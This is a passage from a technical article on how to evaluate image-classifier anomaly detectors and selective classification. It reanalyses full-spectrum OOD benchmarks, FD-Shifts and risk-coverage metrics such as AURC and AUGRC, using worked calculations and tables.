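There are 45,000 clean images. ImageNet-R has about 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, which makes about 50,000 shifted images with the sample from ImageNet-C. If $A$ is MSP's AUROC on the shifted images alone,

$$60.79 = \frac{45}{95} \times 76.02 + \frac{50}{95} \times A$$

and $A$ is about 47%. MSP is therefore slightly worse than chance at telling a shifted image of a known class from a clean image of an unknown one. The calculation assumes that every ID image counts equally, as the published description of the test implies. It doesn't depend much on the exact sizes, since $A$ stays below 50% as long as there are fewer than about 63,000 shifted images.

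The same calculation works for other detectors. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Detector | Near AUROC, clean ID images | Near AUROC, all ID images | Near AUROC, shifted ID images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 50% |
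| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 53% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 60% |

The four detectors rank in the reverse order on shifted images compared with clean ones. With so few detectors this could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to publish the two AUROCs separately.

On far outliers, MSP falls from 85.23% to 72.32%, which implies about 61% on the shifted images. GradNorm falls from 90.25% to 83.49%, which implies about 77%. So, at least with GradNorm, even a cartoon of a known animal tends to score higher than a plant photograph or a texture.

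FPR95 is also a weighted mean over the groups of ID images when anomalies are the positive class, as in OpenOOD v1.5, because the threshold then depends only on the anomalies. If ID images are the positive class, adding shifted images lowers the threshold, and the pooled FPR95 can no longer be computed from the FPR95 values of the separate groups.

### Data augmentation in the full-spectrum test

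Data augmentation changes both the classifier's accuracy on shifted images and the scores a detector gives those images. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full-spectrum test on their six ImageNet-1K classifiers trained with data augmentation. We calculated the two middle columns of the table below from their published results, using the weights above.

| Training method | MSP, near, all ID images | MSP, near, shifted only | Accuracy, shifted only | SHE, near, all ID images | SHE, far, all ID images |
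|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79% | 47.1% | 34.7% | 61.21% | 83.04% |
| RegMixup | 61.32% | 47.2% | 36.5% | 64.71% | 81.23% |
| RandAugment | 61.36% | 47.6% | 36.4% | 64.41% | 76.68% |
| StyleAugment | 62.09% | 49.8% | 38.1% | 66.64% | 82.64% |
| PixMix | 62.51% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 65.02% | 77.03% |
| AugMix | 63.14% | 50.2% | 39.3% | 69.66% | 83.06% |
| DeepAugment | 63.51% | 51.7% | 40.8% | 68.27% | 78.85% |

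(RandAugment applies standard edits at random, RegMixup adds blended images to ordinary training, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network.)

Every method improves near detection with both scores. AugMix with SHE gives the study's best near result for ImageNet-1K, 8.45 points above ordinary training with SHE. With MSP, the same classifier gains only 2.35 points. For far outliers, five of the six methods lower SHE's AUROC, and PixMix lowers it by 6 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation has no clear benefit for far outliers and don't have an explanation.

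The two calculated columns rise nearly together. MSP is the classifier's confidence, so an augmentation that helps the classifier recognise cartoons and foggy pictures should also raise the MSP scores of those images. With the best of these classifiers, MSP is still less than two points above chance on the shifted images. The classifier with DeepAugment still mislabels about three in five of these images, which MSP should also accept under the class rule.

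### Corrupted images are a small part of the test

The full-spectrum test is a weak measure of how corruption affects anomaly detection, because only about 10,000 of its 95,000 ID images are corrupted. If a detector's AUROC on the corrupted images fell from 60% to 30%, its pooled AUROC would fall by only about 3 points. Three in five of the shifted images come from ImageNet-R, so the result reflects performance on cartoons and other styles more than on blur and noise.

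The imbalance is larger for ImageNet-200. That benchmark uses all of ImageNet-R but only a fifth of the classes in the other two sets, or roughly 2,000 images from each. As a result, nearly 90% of its shifted images come from ImageNet-R, and only about 6% are corrupted.

ImageNet-V2 also differs from the other two sets because its pictures are ordinary photographs from a later collection, and nobody would expect a user to notice anything odd about them. Averaging its results with those for cartoons and heavy noise gives a figure that doesn't describe any of the three sets.

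It would therefore be better to report the AUROC for each shifted set, and within ImageNet-C for each corruption type and severity. The 10,000 sampled images are enough to report types and severities separately. Each type has about 667 images, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way for an AUROC near 50%, and each severity has 2,000. A single combination, such as fog at severity 3, has only about 133 images and a margin of about 5 points, so an evaluator should use the full ImageNet-C for results at that level. It has 50,000 images for every combination.

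The ImageNet-OOD study reports separate results for each kind of shift. Yang and colleagues used the 637 new classes of ImageNet-OOD as anomalies and varied only the in-distribution images. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the known classes. The AUROCs are averages over 13 convolutional networks.

| Detector | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
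| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Largest cosine similarity | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |

The five detectors are within about a point of each other on clean images but far apart on shifted ones. MSP has the highest AUROC in all three shifted-image columns, although its lead over cosine similarity on ImageNet-C is negligible. Corruptions hurt every detector less than style changes do, which a single pooled figure would hide.

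### What makes the scores fall

These scores may be low because the detectors react to unusual appearance itself, or because the shifted images are harder to recognise, in which case a low score would be appropriate. Yang and colleagues ran three experiments that help to distinguish these explanations.

The main comparison is between shifted images and new classes that are equally far from the training data. They again measured distance using the features of a network trained without labels. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances, and computed the AUROC of each subset against ordinary ImageNet images.

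At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged images of known classes in new styles more readily than images of new classes. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two intercepts didn't overlap for any of the three detectors.

The result depends on how well the distances reflect visual differences. Training of this kind teaches a network to give similar features to differently coloured or blurred copies of a picture. A cartoon may therefore be closer to a photograph in those features than it looks to a person or to an ordinary classifier. If so, the ImageNet-R images are more unusual than the matched ImageNet-OOD images, which explains part of the gap. The intercepts also describe images at distance zero, where there may be hardly any data.

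The second experiment changes the appearance of an image without changing the correct answer. A ResNet-50 recognises a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all give it a higher score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After a modest zoom, the network still recognises the ostrich with 98% confidence. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that the zoomed ostrich still outscores.

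| Detector | Share outscored after the zoom |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

The classifier recognises the zoomed ostrich easily, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the lower scores of ViM and ReAct. However, this is only one picture, and probably a striking one. It would be easy to repeat the experiment on thousands of images that the classifier still labels correctly with high confidence.

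In the third experiment, Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so they expected every detector to score at chance. The detectors scored close to chance on the new classes of ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred ImageNet-C images as anomalies and gave heavily noisy ones higher scores than clean images. They also tended to treat ImageNet-R images as normal.

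Blur and noise presumably change the size of the activations in any network, trained or not, and many scores depend on that size. The experiment shows that corruption can change a score even when the network is untrained. It doesn't show how much of this effect remains after training. For ImageNet-R, at least, the effect must change direction, because the trained networks give those images low scores.

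Based on these experiments, newer detectors are probably more sensitive to appearance than MSP. The evidence is stronger for style and zoom than for the 15 corruptions, which appear only in the experiment with untrained networks and in the averages above.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that adjusting the scores can't solve such problems. It criticizes the whole practice of training a classifier on known classes and then using the classifier's features or uncertainty to find anomalies. A distance-based detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a detector such as MSP measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Neither is the same as testing whether the image comes from a different distribution.

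Each substitution fails in two ways. An anomaly can look like a known class to the network, as dogs did to the one trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. An image of a known class can also look like an anomaly because it is ambiguous between two labels or has unusual features. Heavy noise can make an image of a beagle both ambiguous and unusual.

The paper trains an "oracle" to estimate how much of the error comes from the features themselves. The oracle is a linear classifier trained to separate the features of known images from those of outliers, whereas an ordinary detector isn't trained on the outliers it has to detect. The paper tests the oracle with two ResNets and two vision transformers, on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Even the oracle can't cleanly separate the harder outliers from known images, and the paper calls its remaining error irreducible.

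That word is too strong for this experiment, because a linear rule on the last layer's features only estimates what those features contain. A more flexible rule could find more, and a detector can also use earlier layers. For the vision transformers, choosing the best feature directions for each outlier dataset closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle, so the features did contain the useful information.

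The paper also considers the usual remedies, including ensembles, training on outliers, an extra "unseen" class, larger models and generative models, and concludes that none removes the mismatch. The detectors can still be useful even if their scores do not measure exactly the right thing, since an AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is well above chance. The size of the mismatch seems to depend on training. MOS does better than MSP on shifted images, and DINOv2's lead over an ordinary ImageNet classifier also held in the full-spectrum tests by Zhang and colleagues.

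The question that the paper says detectors should answer has a further problem. The paper includes covariate shift among the kinds of shift in the task, so a blurred beagle does come from a different distribution. A detector that answered this question perfectly would follow the appearance rule. In a full-spectrum test, it would reject every shifted image and do worse than many of the detectors that the paper criticises. The paper's argument is most convincing for new classes, where everyone agrees on what the detector should do.

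### Corrupting the anomalies as well

Full-spectrum tests usually shift only images of the known classes. But a camera that blurs those images will also blur anomalies, so evaluators should test the detector on blurred anomalies too.

One of the benchmarks by Yang, Zhou and Liu includes some. Its known classes are those of CIFAR-10, partly in corrupted form, and its outliers include both CIFAR-100 and a corrupted copy of CIFAR-100. The results show how corruption changes the difficulty of the same anomalies:

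| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| ODIN | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| Energy | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.1% | 68.1% |
| SEM | 74.7% | 78.9% |

Four of the five detectors do 4 to 7 points better when the anomalies are corrupted. The corruption lowers the anomalies' scores, which improves the test result even though the classes are the same and the detectors are no better at recognising new ones. Yang, Zhou and Liu count the corrupted copy as a far-outlier dataset, although its content is as close to CIFAR-10 as that of the clean near-outlier version.

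A simple model shows what we can learn from corrupting the ID images, the anomalies or both. Suppose all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Anomalies score $d = 1$ lower on average than ID images, and corruption lowers the average score of either group by $c = 1.1$. If the average ID score is higher than the average anomaly score by $\delta$, the AUROC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

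| | Clean anomalies | Corrupted anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ID images | 76% ($\delta = d$) | 93% ($\delta = d + c$) |
| Corrupted ID images | 47% ($\delta = d - c$) | 76% ($\delta = d$) |

We chose the two constants so that the left column matches MSP's results on clean and shifted ImageNet images. The same detector would reach 93% on a test with clean ID images and corrupted anomalies, purely because it reacts to corruption. When both the ID images and the anomalies are corrupted, the effect cancels and the AUROC returns to 76%. In practice, corruption also hides the details that distinguish a wolf from a husky. If it halved $d$, the bottom right cell would fall to 64%, and the detector would really be worse at recognising new classes.

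Corrupting both the ID images and the anomalies can therefore separate two problems that a full-spectrum test mixes together. If a detector does badly when only the ID images are corrupted but well when both are, it can still tell the classes apart, and the corruption has only shifted its scores. A threshold that adapts to image quality might then be enough. If the detector does badly in both cases, the corruption has removed information it needs, which no threshold can restore.

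For this to work, the ID images and the outliers must have the same corruption. If the evaluator pools all severities, many pairs consist of a heavily corrupted beagle and a lightly corrupted wolf, so the AUROC again partly measures the difference in corruption. Computing the AUROC within each combination of type and severity and then averaging avoids this problem. This is easy to set up because the 15 corruptions are algorithms that anyone can run on an outlier dataset. The outliers should be the same size as the ID images when they are corrupted, since a blur of fixed width does more damage to a small image.

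Noda and colleagues take a related approach in ImageNet-FS-X, which extends ImageNet-X by adding covariate shift to the unknown classes as well as the known ones. This is convenient because ImageNet-C already contains matching corrupted images for both groups of classes.

Adversarial tests can also alter both the anomalous and the normal images. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector gives attackers another target, and that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors. An attacker might change a few pixel values in a picture of a wolf until the detector accepts it, or in a picture of a beagle until the detector rejects it. Evaluators should report adversarial and corruption results separately.

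## Scoring rejection and accuracy together

An anomaly test that follows the class rule does not score the classifier's labels, even when the test includes corrupted images. Someone who wants to avoid wrong answers needs a score for the classifier and detector together.

Suppose the dog-breed classifier receives 100 images. Sixty are clean photographs of known breeds, and it labels 54 of them correctly. Thirty are corrupted photographs of known breeds, and it labels 15 correctly. The other ten show no known breed, so any label is wrong. That makes 31 wrong answers without a detector. Now compare two detectors that each reject 25 images:

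| Images | Number | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled correctly | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Clean, labelled wrongly | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Corrupted, labelled correctly | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Corrupted, labelled wrongly | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Novel | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong answers among the 75 accepted | | 21 (28%) | 6 (8%) |

A scores much higher than B on a full-spectrum test, which counts corrupted images of known breeds as ID. If accepted images score 1 and rejected ones 0, A has an AUROC of 92% and B has 58%. But A barely helps anyone who acts on the answers. It rejects 25 images and leaves an error rate of 28%, while rejecting 25 at random would leave about 31%. A detector that rejected only the ten novel images would do better than A, with 21 errors in 90 answers, or 23%.

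### Risk and coverage

Research on classifiers that may decline to answer goes by the name of selective classification. It describes a system with two numbers, coverage (the share of images accepted) and risk (the error rate among them). Let $e_i$ be 1 if the label for image $x_i$ is wrong, as it always is for a novel image, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and a threshold $\lambda$,

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) \ge \lambda], \qquad \text{risk}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) \ge \lambda]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) \ge \lambda]}$$

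Both detectors above have a coverage of 75%, with risks of 28% and 8%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. It ends at a coverage of 100%, where the risk is the classifier's error rate. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric because it depends both on how many mistakes the classifier makes and on how well the detector ranks them.

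AURC has a flaw, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out to repair. At low coverage, risk is an average over very few images, so one confident mistake can dominate it. Here are three ways of ranking ten images, from the highest confidence score to the lowest:

| Ranking | Places of the wrongly labelled images | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC | AUGRC |
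|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Q | 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| R | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 24.4% | 16.5% |

P and Q have the same accuracy and separate correct from incorrect predictions equally badly, but P's AURC is two and a half times Q's. R is worse than P on both measures, yet has a better AURC. P's most confident prediction is wrong, so its risk is 100% at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% and 33% at 30%. These high values raise its AURC, which averages risk across coverage levels.

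Traub and colleagues replace risk with generalised risk, which divides the accepted mistakes by all $N$ images instead of by the accepted ones:

$$\text{generalised risk}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i\, \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) \ge \lambda]$$

For the two dog-breed detectors, this is 21% and 6%. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve is AUGRC. If $a$ is the accuracy on all the test images and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a correctly labelled image outscores a wrongly labelled one, then

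$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For ranking Q, that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 10%. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two images drawn at random, either both are misclassified or only one is and it has the higher score.

The flaw shows up in Traub and colleagues' comparison of two real detectors on CIFAR-10. One had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. Four very confident mistakes, out of the more accurate system's 446, were enough to produce the peaks in the first quarter of its curve. Most of the confident mistakes were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may magnify the effect of bad labels.

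For a system with a fixed threshold, ordinary risk is still the right number to give users. Someone using B wants to know that 8% of the answers it gives are wrong. The 6% is more useful to the operator, who wants to know what fraction of all incoming images will get a wrong answer.

### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to put these ideas into practice. It responds to three pitfalls that they see in earlier evaluations:

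1. Several fields claim to catch a classifier's mistakes, but each has its own metrics and leaves out the others' methods. The usual metric for detecting misclassified images, $\text{AUROC}_f$, also misleads when a detector changes how the classifier trains. If the change causes extra mistakes that are easy to spot, $\text{AUROC}_f$ goes up.
2. Tests of rejection cover few causes of failure. Robustness benchmarks include many kinds of covariate shift, while detectors mostly face either unshifted images or new classes.
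3. Anomaly tests check whether a detector finds outliers, although the papers promise to find mistakes.

ConfidNet illustrates the problem with $\text{AUROC}_f$. It trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it has a higher $\text{AUROC}_f$ than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages MSP over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also makes the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the AURC is 6.7% with dropout and 7.3% with ConfidNet, so dropout gives fewer wrong answers overall despite its poorer ranking.

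FD-Shifts has six training datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, broad groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS), wildlife camera pictures (iWildCam) and microscope images of tissue from several hospitals (Camelyon-17). The CIFAR classifiers are tested on the 15 standard corruption types at five severities. Others are tested on unfamiliar subclasses of a known class, new camera locations or new hospitals. Some classifiers are also tested on new classes. The detectors include MSP, the largest logit, the entropy of the softmax output, several versions with dropout, ConfidNet, two other methods that train the network to estimate its own reliability, and the Mahalanobis detector. Jaeger and colleagues ran most of them on small convolutional networks and some on a vision transformer, usually with five training runs each.

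These are some of the AURCs for the vision transformer:

| Test | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| BREEDS, unfamiliar subclasses | 10.5% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as novel classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |

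MSP, with or without dropout, was the best or close to the best on every unshifted test and every covariate shift. Methods from the anomaly detection literature had an advantage only on new classes. On the wildlife camera data, choosing the Mahalanobis detector because of its results on new classes would more than double the AURC.

These results use AURC, so small differences between methods are not very reliable. When Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images, so the change came from the metric. The gap on the wildlife camera images is much too large to depend on a few confident mistakes.

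A separate comparison also favours softmax scores, at least without distribution shift. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. An ensemble (several networks whose softmax outputs are averaged) had the best average rank at every coverage, and MSP from a single network had the second-lowest average error. But at least seven other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble. Some more elaborate methods did badly. One trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors, and on datasets with more than two classes its relative error was the same at 70% coverage as at 99%.

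### Rounding errors in the softmax baseline

Rounding errors can make MSP look worse than it is. When the top logit is far ahead, the computer rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1, and all images with that score are tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that, with the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened on 82% of images for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax raised $\text{AUROC}_f$ from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network. They point out that the problem affects any comparison that uses MSP on a vision transformer as the baseline, including published work on anomaly detection.

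### Why FD-Shifts leaves out misclassified images when testing new classes

In its tests of new classes, FD-Shifts drops every ID image that the classifier gets wrong, leaving only correctly classified ID images and novel images. An ordinary anomaly test would reward the detector for accepting the misclassified images. AURC would penalise it for accepting them, so Jaeger and colleagues exclude them to keep the detection of misclassified images out of a test meant for new classes. The classifier's accuracy still affects the result, because a less accurate classifier leaves fewer correct images in the test and so has a higher AURC.

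The exclusion is sensible for measuring one ability, but it limits what the result means. Applied to our 100 images, it would remove the 21 known images with wrong labels. A would then accept 54 correct images and no novel ones, for a risk of zero, although 28% of the answers it accepts in the full set are wrong. B would accept 69 correct images and 6 novel ones, for a risk of 8%. The new-class results in FD-Shifts therefore can't replace a test in which ordinary mistakes, corruption and novel images occur together.

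### ImageNet-OOD and the gains from accepting mistakes

The ImageNet-OOD study also scored its nine detectors on how well they caught the classifier's mistakes. Yang and colleagues report that none of the recent detectors beats MSP at this task, and conclude that they offer no practical benefit for it. They list several papers that reach the same conclusion, including one by Guérin and colleagues and one by Averly and Chao, both from 2023.

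They also attribute the same detectors' better results on older benchmarks to ignoring misclassified ID images rather than to detecting more anomalies. The comparison of MSP and GRAM by Krumpl and colleagues shows how this can happen. MSP's AUROC was 90.7% with correctly classified ID images and 67.7% with misclassified ones, while GRAM's was 89.7% with both. If the classifier's accuracy is 76%, weighting the two groups by size gives MSP 85.2% and GRAM 89.7%. GRAM would lead by 4.5 points on the ordinary test only because it gives high scores to images that the classifier gets wrong, since it is a point worse than MSP at separating anomalies from correctly classified images.

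An evaluator can find out whether a new detector has this kind of advantage by reporting the two AUROCs separately.

### When the purpose is to find new classes

Yang and colleagues argue that new-class tests are still relevant to systems that keep learning after release. Someone collecting new classes for such a system has no use for a detector that flags images of known classes that the classifier has mislabelled. Risk is therefore a less suitable measure for this use than the share of novel images found and the number of known images someone must look through to find them.

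When anomalies are rare, a detector can also miss all of them and still have a low risk. Suppose 1,000 images include 10 anomalies, and the classifier mislabels 50 of the 990 known images. One detector rejects all 50 mislabelled images and accepts every anomaly. Another rejects all 10 anomalies and 40 of the mislabelled images. Both reject 50 images and leave 10 wrong answers among the remaining 950, a risk of 1.1%. If the anomalies come from patients with a disease the classifier has never seen, the two detectors are not equally safe. Results should therefore report the number of accepted anomalies separately.

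Rare known classes can suffer in the same way. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. With the threshold set for 70% coverage, 11 of the methods rejected so many members of the rare class that its share of the accepted cases was less than half its original share. The error rate on the accepted cases can therefore be low partly because many of the hard, rare cases were rejected.

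### Separate costs

One way to reconcile the two purposes is to assign a penalty to each kind of outcome. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) starts from a classical rule by Chow, which gives a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a rejection a smaller penalty $\varepsilon$. The best policy is then to reject an image when the probability of a wrong answer exceeds $\varepsilon$. To treat anomalies separately, we need three penalties: $c_e$ for a wrong label on an accepted known image, $c_r$ for rejecting a known image that the classifier labelled correctly, and $c_a$ for accepting an anomaly.

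In the 100-image example, A accepts 21 mislabelled known images and needlessly rejects 15 correct ones, while B's only faults are 6 accepted anomalies. The total costs are

$$C_A = 21\,c_e + 15\,c_r, \qquad C_B = 6\,c_a$$

If a needless rejection carries a fifth of the penalty for an ordinary error, A's total penalty is 24 units. A is then the better choice only if accepting an anomaly is more than four times as bad as mislabelling a beagle, which could be true in a hospital but is unlikely in a phone app.

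The same costs show what an ideal confidence score would look like. For an image $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the label is right if the image shows a known class, and let $o(x)$ be the odds that it shows a new one. If $\pi$ is the probability of a new class, $o = \pi/(1-\pi)$. Accepting the image has an expected cost of $(1-\pi)(1-p)\,c_e + \pi\, c_a$, and rejecting it costs $(1-\pi)\,p\,c_r$. Dividing both by $1-\pi$ and rearranging, the system should accept the image when

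$$p(x) - \frac{c_a}{c_e + c_r}\; o(x) \;\ge\; \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_r}$$

MSP estimates only $p(x)$, and a pure novelty detector estimates only $o(x)$, the odds that the image shows something new. The two can rank images very differently. A badly blurred beagle may have $p = 0.6$ and $o = 0.02$, while a clear picture of a husky-like animal may have $p = 0.95$ and $o = 0.25$, because it could well be a wolf.

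With all three costs equal to 1, the left side is 0.59 for the beagle and 0.83 for the husky-like animal, so both are above the threshold of 0.5 and the husky-like animal ranks higher. If accepting an anomaly costs 5 instead, the values are 0.55 and 0.33, so the system should still accept the beagle but reject the husky-like animal. No fixed score can produce both rankings. The decision also depends on how common anomalies are, because the odds of an anomaly fall in proportion as anomalies become rarer. If wolves were ten times less common, the system would accept the husky-like animal even at the higher cost.

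Nobody knows $p(x)$ or $o(x)$ exactly, so methods combine rough substitutes for them. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, merges a softmax score with a score from anomaly detection. Liang and colleagues note that even the papers proposing such combinations tested the detection of mistakes separately from the detection of new classes. Liang and colleagues instead put all the images into one test.

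### How the mix of images decides the ranking

Liang and colleagues took classifiers that others had already trained and computed AURC on clean ImageNet images, corrupted ones from ImageNet-C and novel ones from OpenImage-O. They also proposed a simple confidence score, the margin between the two largest logits. A small margin means that two labels are close rivals, and for a novel image one would expect no clear winner. The table gives AURCs for EVA, the most accurate of their classifiers:

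| Confidence score | Clean only | Clean and corrupted | Clean and novel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.4% | 4.8% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| MSP | 3.4% | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| SIRC | 3.4% | 5.8% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.6% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| ViM | 8.3% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| Energy | 6.9% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Nearest neighbours has the lowest AURC on clean and novel images (the third column) but falls behind MSP in every other column. The last column combines 50,000 clean images, 950,000 corrupted ones (19 corruption types at severity 3) and 17,256 novel ones. Corrupted images are 93% of this total and novel ones less than 2%, so the last column closely follows the second instead of weighting the three types evenly. In the third column, novel images make up 26%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type could well put nearest neighbours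 ahead.

SIRC performs barely better than MSP on this classifier, and worse when novel images are common. The result comes from one implementation, which Liang and colleagues tuned on a small sample of clean images, so other combined scores may still do better.

The margin's advantage is largest when the system answers only for images with the highest confidence scores. On clean and novel images, the margin's average risk over coverages up to 10% is 1.0%, compared with 13.1% for MSP. With MSP, some novel images evidently score higher than almost all known ones.

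Part of the reason may be that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged but can change how MSP ranks the images. Suppose one image has a single rival class, 1 below the top logit, and another has four rivals, each 1.5 below. Their MSPs are 73% and 53%. If the network's logits were four times as large, the MSPs would be 98.2% and 99.0%, and the second image would rank higher. The margin ranks the second image higher at any scale. Rounding could also have hurt MSP here, so the comparison is worth repeating with 64-bit numbers.

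On wildlife camera images, the margin has no such lead. Liang and colleagues report AURCs of 10.0% for the margin, 10.1% for MSP and 34.4% for energy on a mixture of familiar and new camera locations. They conclude that existing anomaly scores don't work well for catching all kinds of error together. The margin results refine the finding from FD-Shifts by showing that MSP can be beaten, though by another simple measure of how undecided the classifier is. The newest of their four main ImageNet classifiers dates from 2023, so the size of the margin's lead may differ on later models.

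The mix also affects AURC in tests that contain no corruption. In FD-Shifts, the small network trained on CIFAR-10 has an AURC of 42.9% with SVHN as the novel images and 22.6% with CIFAR-100, both with MSP. House numbers thus appear to be much harder to reject. But SVHN supplies 26,032 images and CIFAR-100 only 10,000, against roughly 8,500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images in either case. If a share $a$ of the test images has correct labels, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of

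$$\int_a^1 \Big(1 - \frac{a}{c}\Big)\, dc = 1 - a + a \ln a$$

where $c$ is the coverage. Up to $c = a$, the system accepts only right answers, and beyond that point it has nothing left to accept but wrong ones. This minimum is about 41% for the SVHN test and 18% for the CIFAR-100 test. MSP is therefore 2 points above the minimum with house numbers and 4 points above it with CIFAR-100, which suggests that the house numbers are actually the easier ones.

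Evaluators don't have to settle on one mix in advance. For a fixed threshold, they can record two figures for each group $g$ of images: the share accepted, $a_g$, and the share accepted with a wrong label, $w_g$. If a reader expects the groups in proportions $m_g$, then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_g m_g\, w_g}{\sum_g m_g\, a_g}$$

For the two detectors at the start of this section, this gives:

| Clean | Corrupted | Novel | Risk with A | Risk with B |
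|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

With an even split of clean and novel images, which is close to what some anomaly benchmarks use, A appears four times as safe as B. Without corrupted images, A has the lower risk when novel images make up more than about 14% of the set. Coverage also changes with the mix (in the last row, it is 50% for A and 75% for B), so a table like this should list it beside the risk.

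### Using a clean threshold on corrupted images

A threshold set on held-out images gives close to the intended coverage when later images resemble them. Pugnana and colleagues checked this for target coverages from 70% to 99%. On datasets with more than two classes, four of their methods, including MSP, never fell more than two percentage points below the target.

Corruption breaks this link because it changes the scores. In the simple model from the previous section, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and corruption lowers them by 1.1 on average. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean images then accepts only 71% of corrupted ones. If 300 of every 1,000 incoming images are corrupted, the system rejects about 123 images instead of the planned 50, leaving more images for someone to check. A corruption that raised the scores would reduce rejections and let more wrong answers through.

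A threshold chosen to limit risk can also fail when the images shift. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that looks for the highest coverage at which the risk will very probably stay below a chosen limit. They applied it to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 15%. The risk exceeded the limit at most negligibly on clean test images, but it went over the limit on corrupted ones. They suggest that making the guarantee stricter when setting the threshold may offset some of the expected shift, but a guarantee under unknown shifts is still an open problem.

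A drop in coverage can be acceptable if it keeps out wrong answers. In the 100-image example, A and B both accept half of the corrupted images, but B rejects the ones the classifier gets wrong. Results for corrupted images should therefore include both coverage and risk.

Lowering the threshold to restore normal coverage can raise the risk. An operator can make this change without labels, using the scores of recent images. Suppose the operator of B wants to accept 27 of the 30 corrupted images, to match its 90% coverage on clean ones. The classifier labels only 15 of the 30 correctly, so at least 12 of the 27 answers will be wrong, a risk of at least 44%. No choice of detector can avoid this, because the limit comes from the classifier's accuracy. The operator can accept the lower coverage, accept the higher risk, or find a classifier that is more accurate on such images. Measuring the new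 risk requires labels for at least a sample of the corrupted images.
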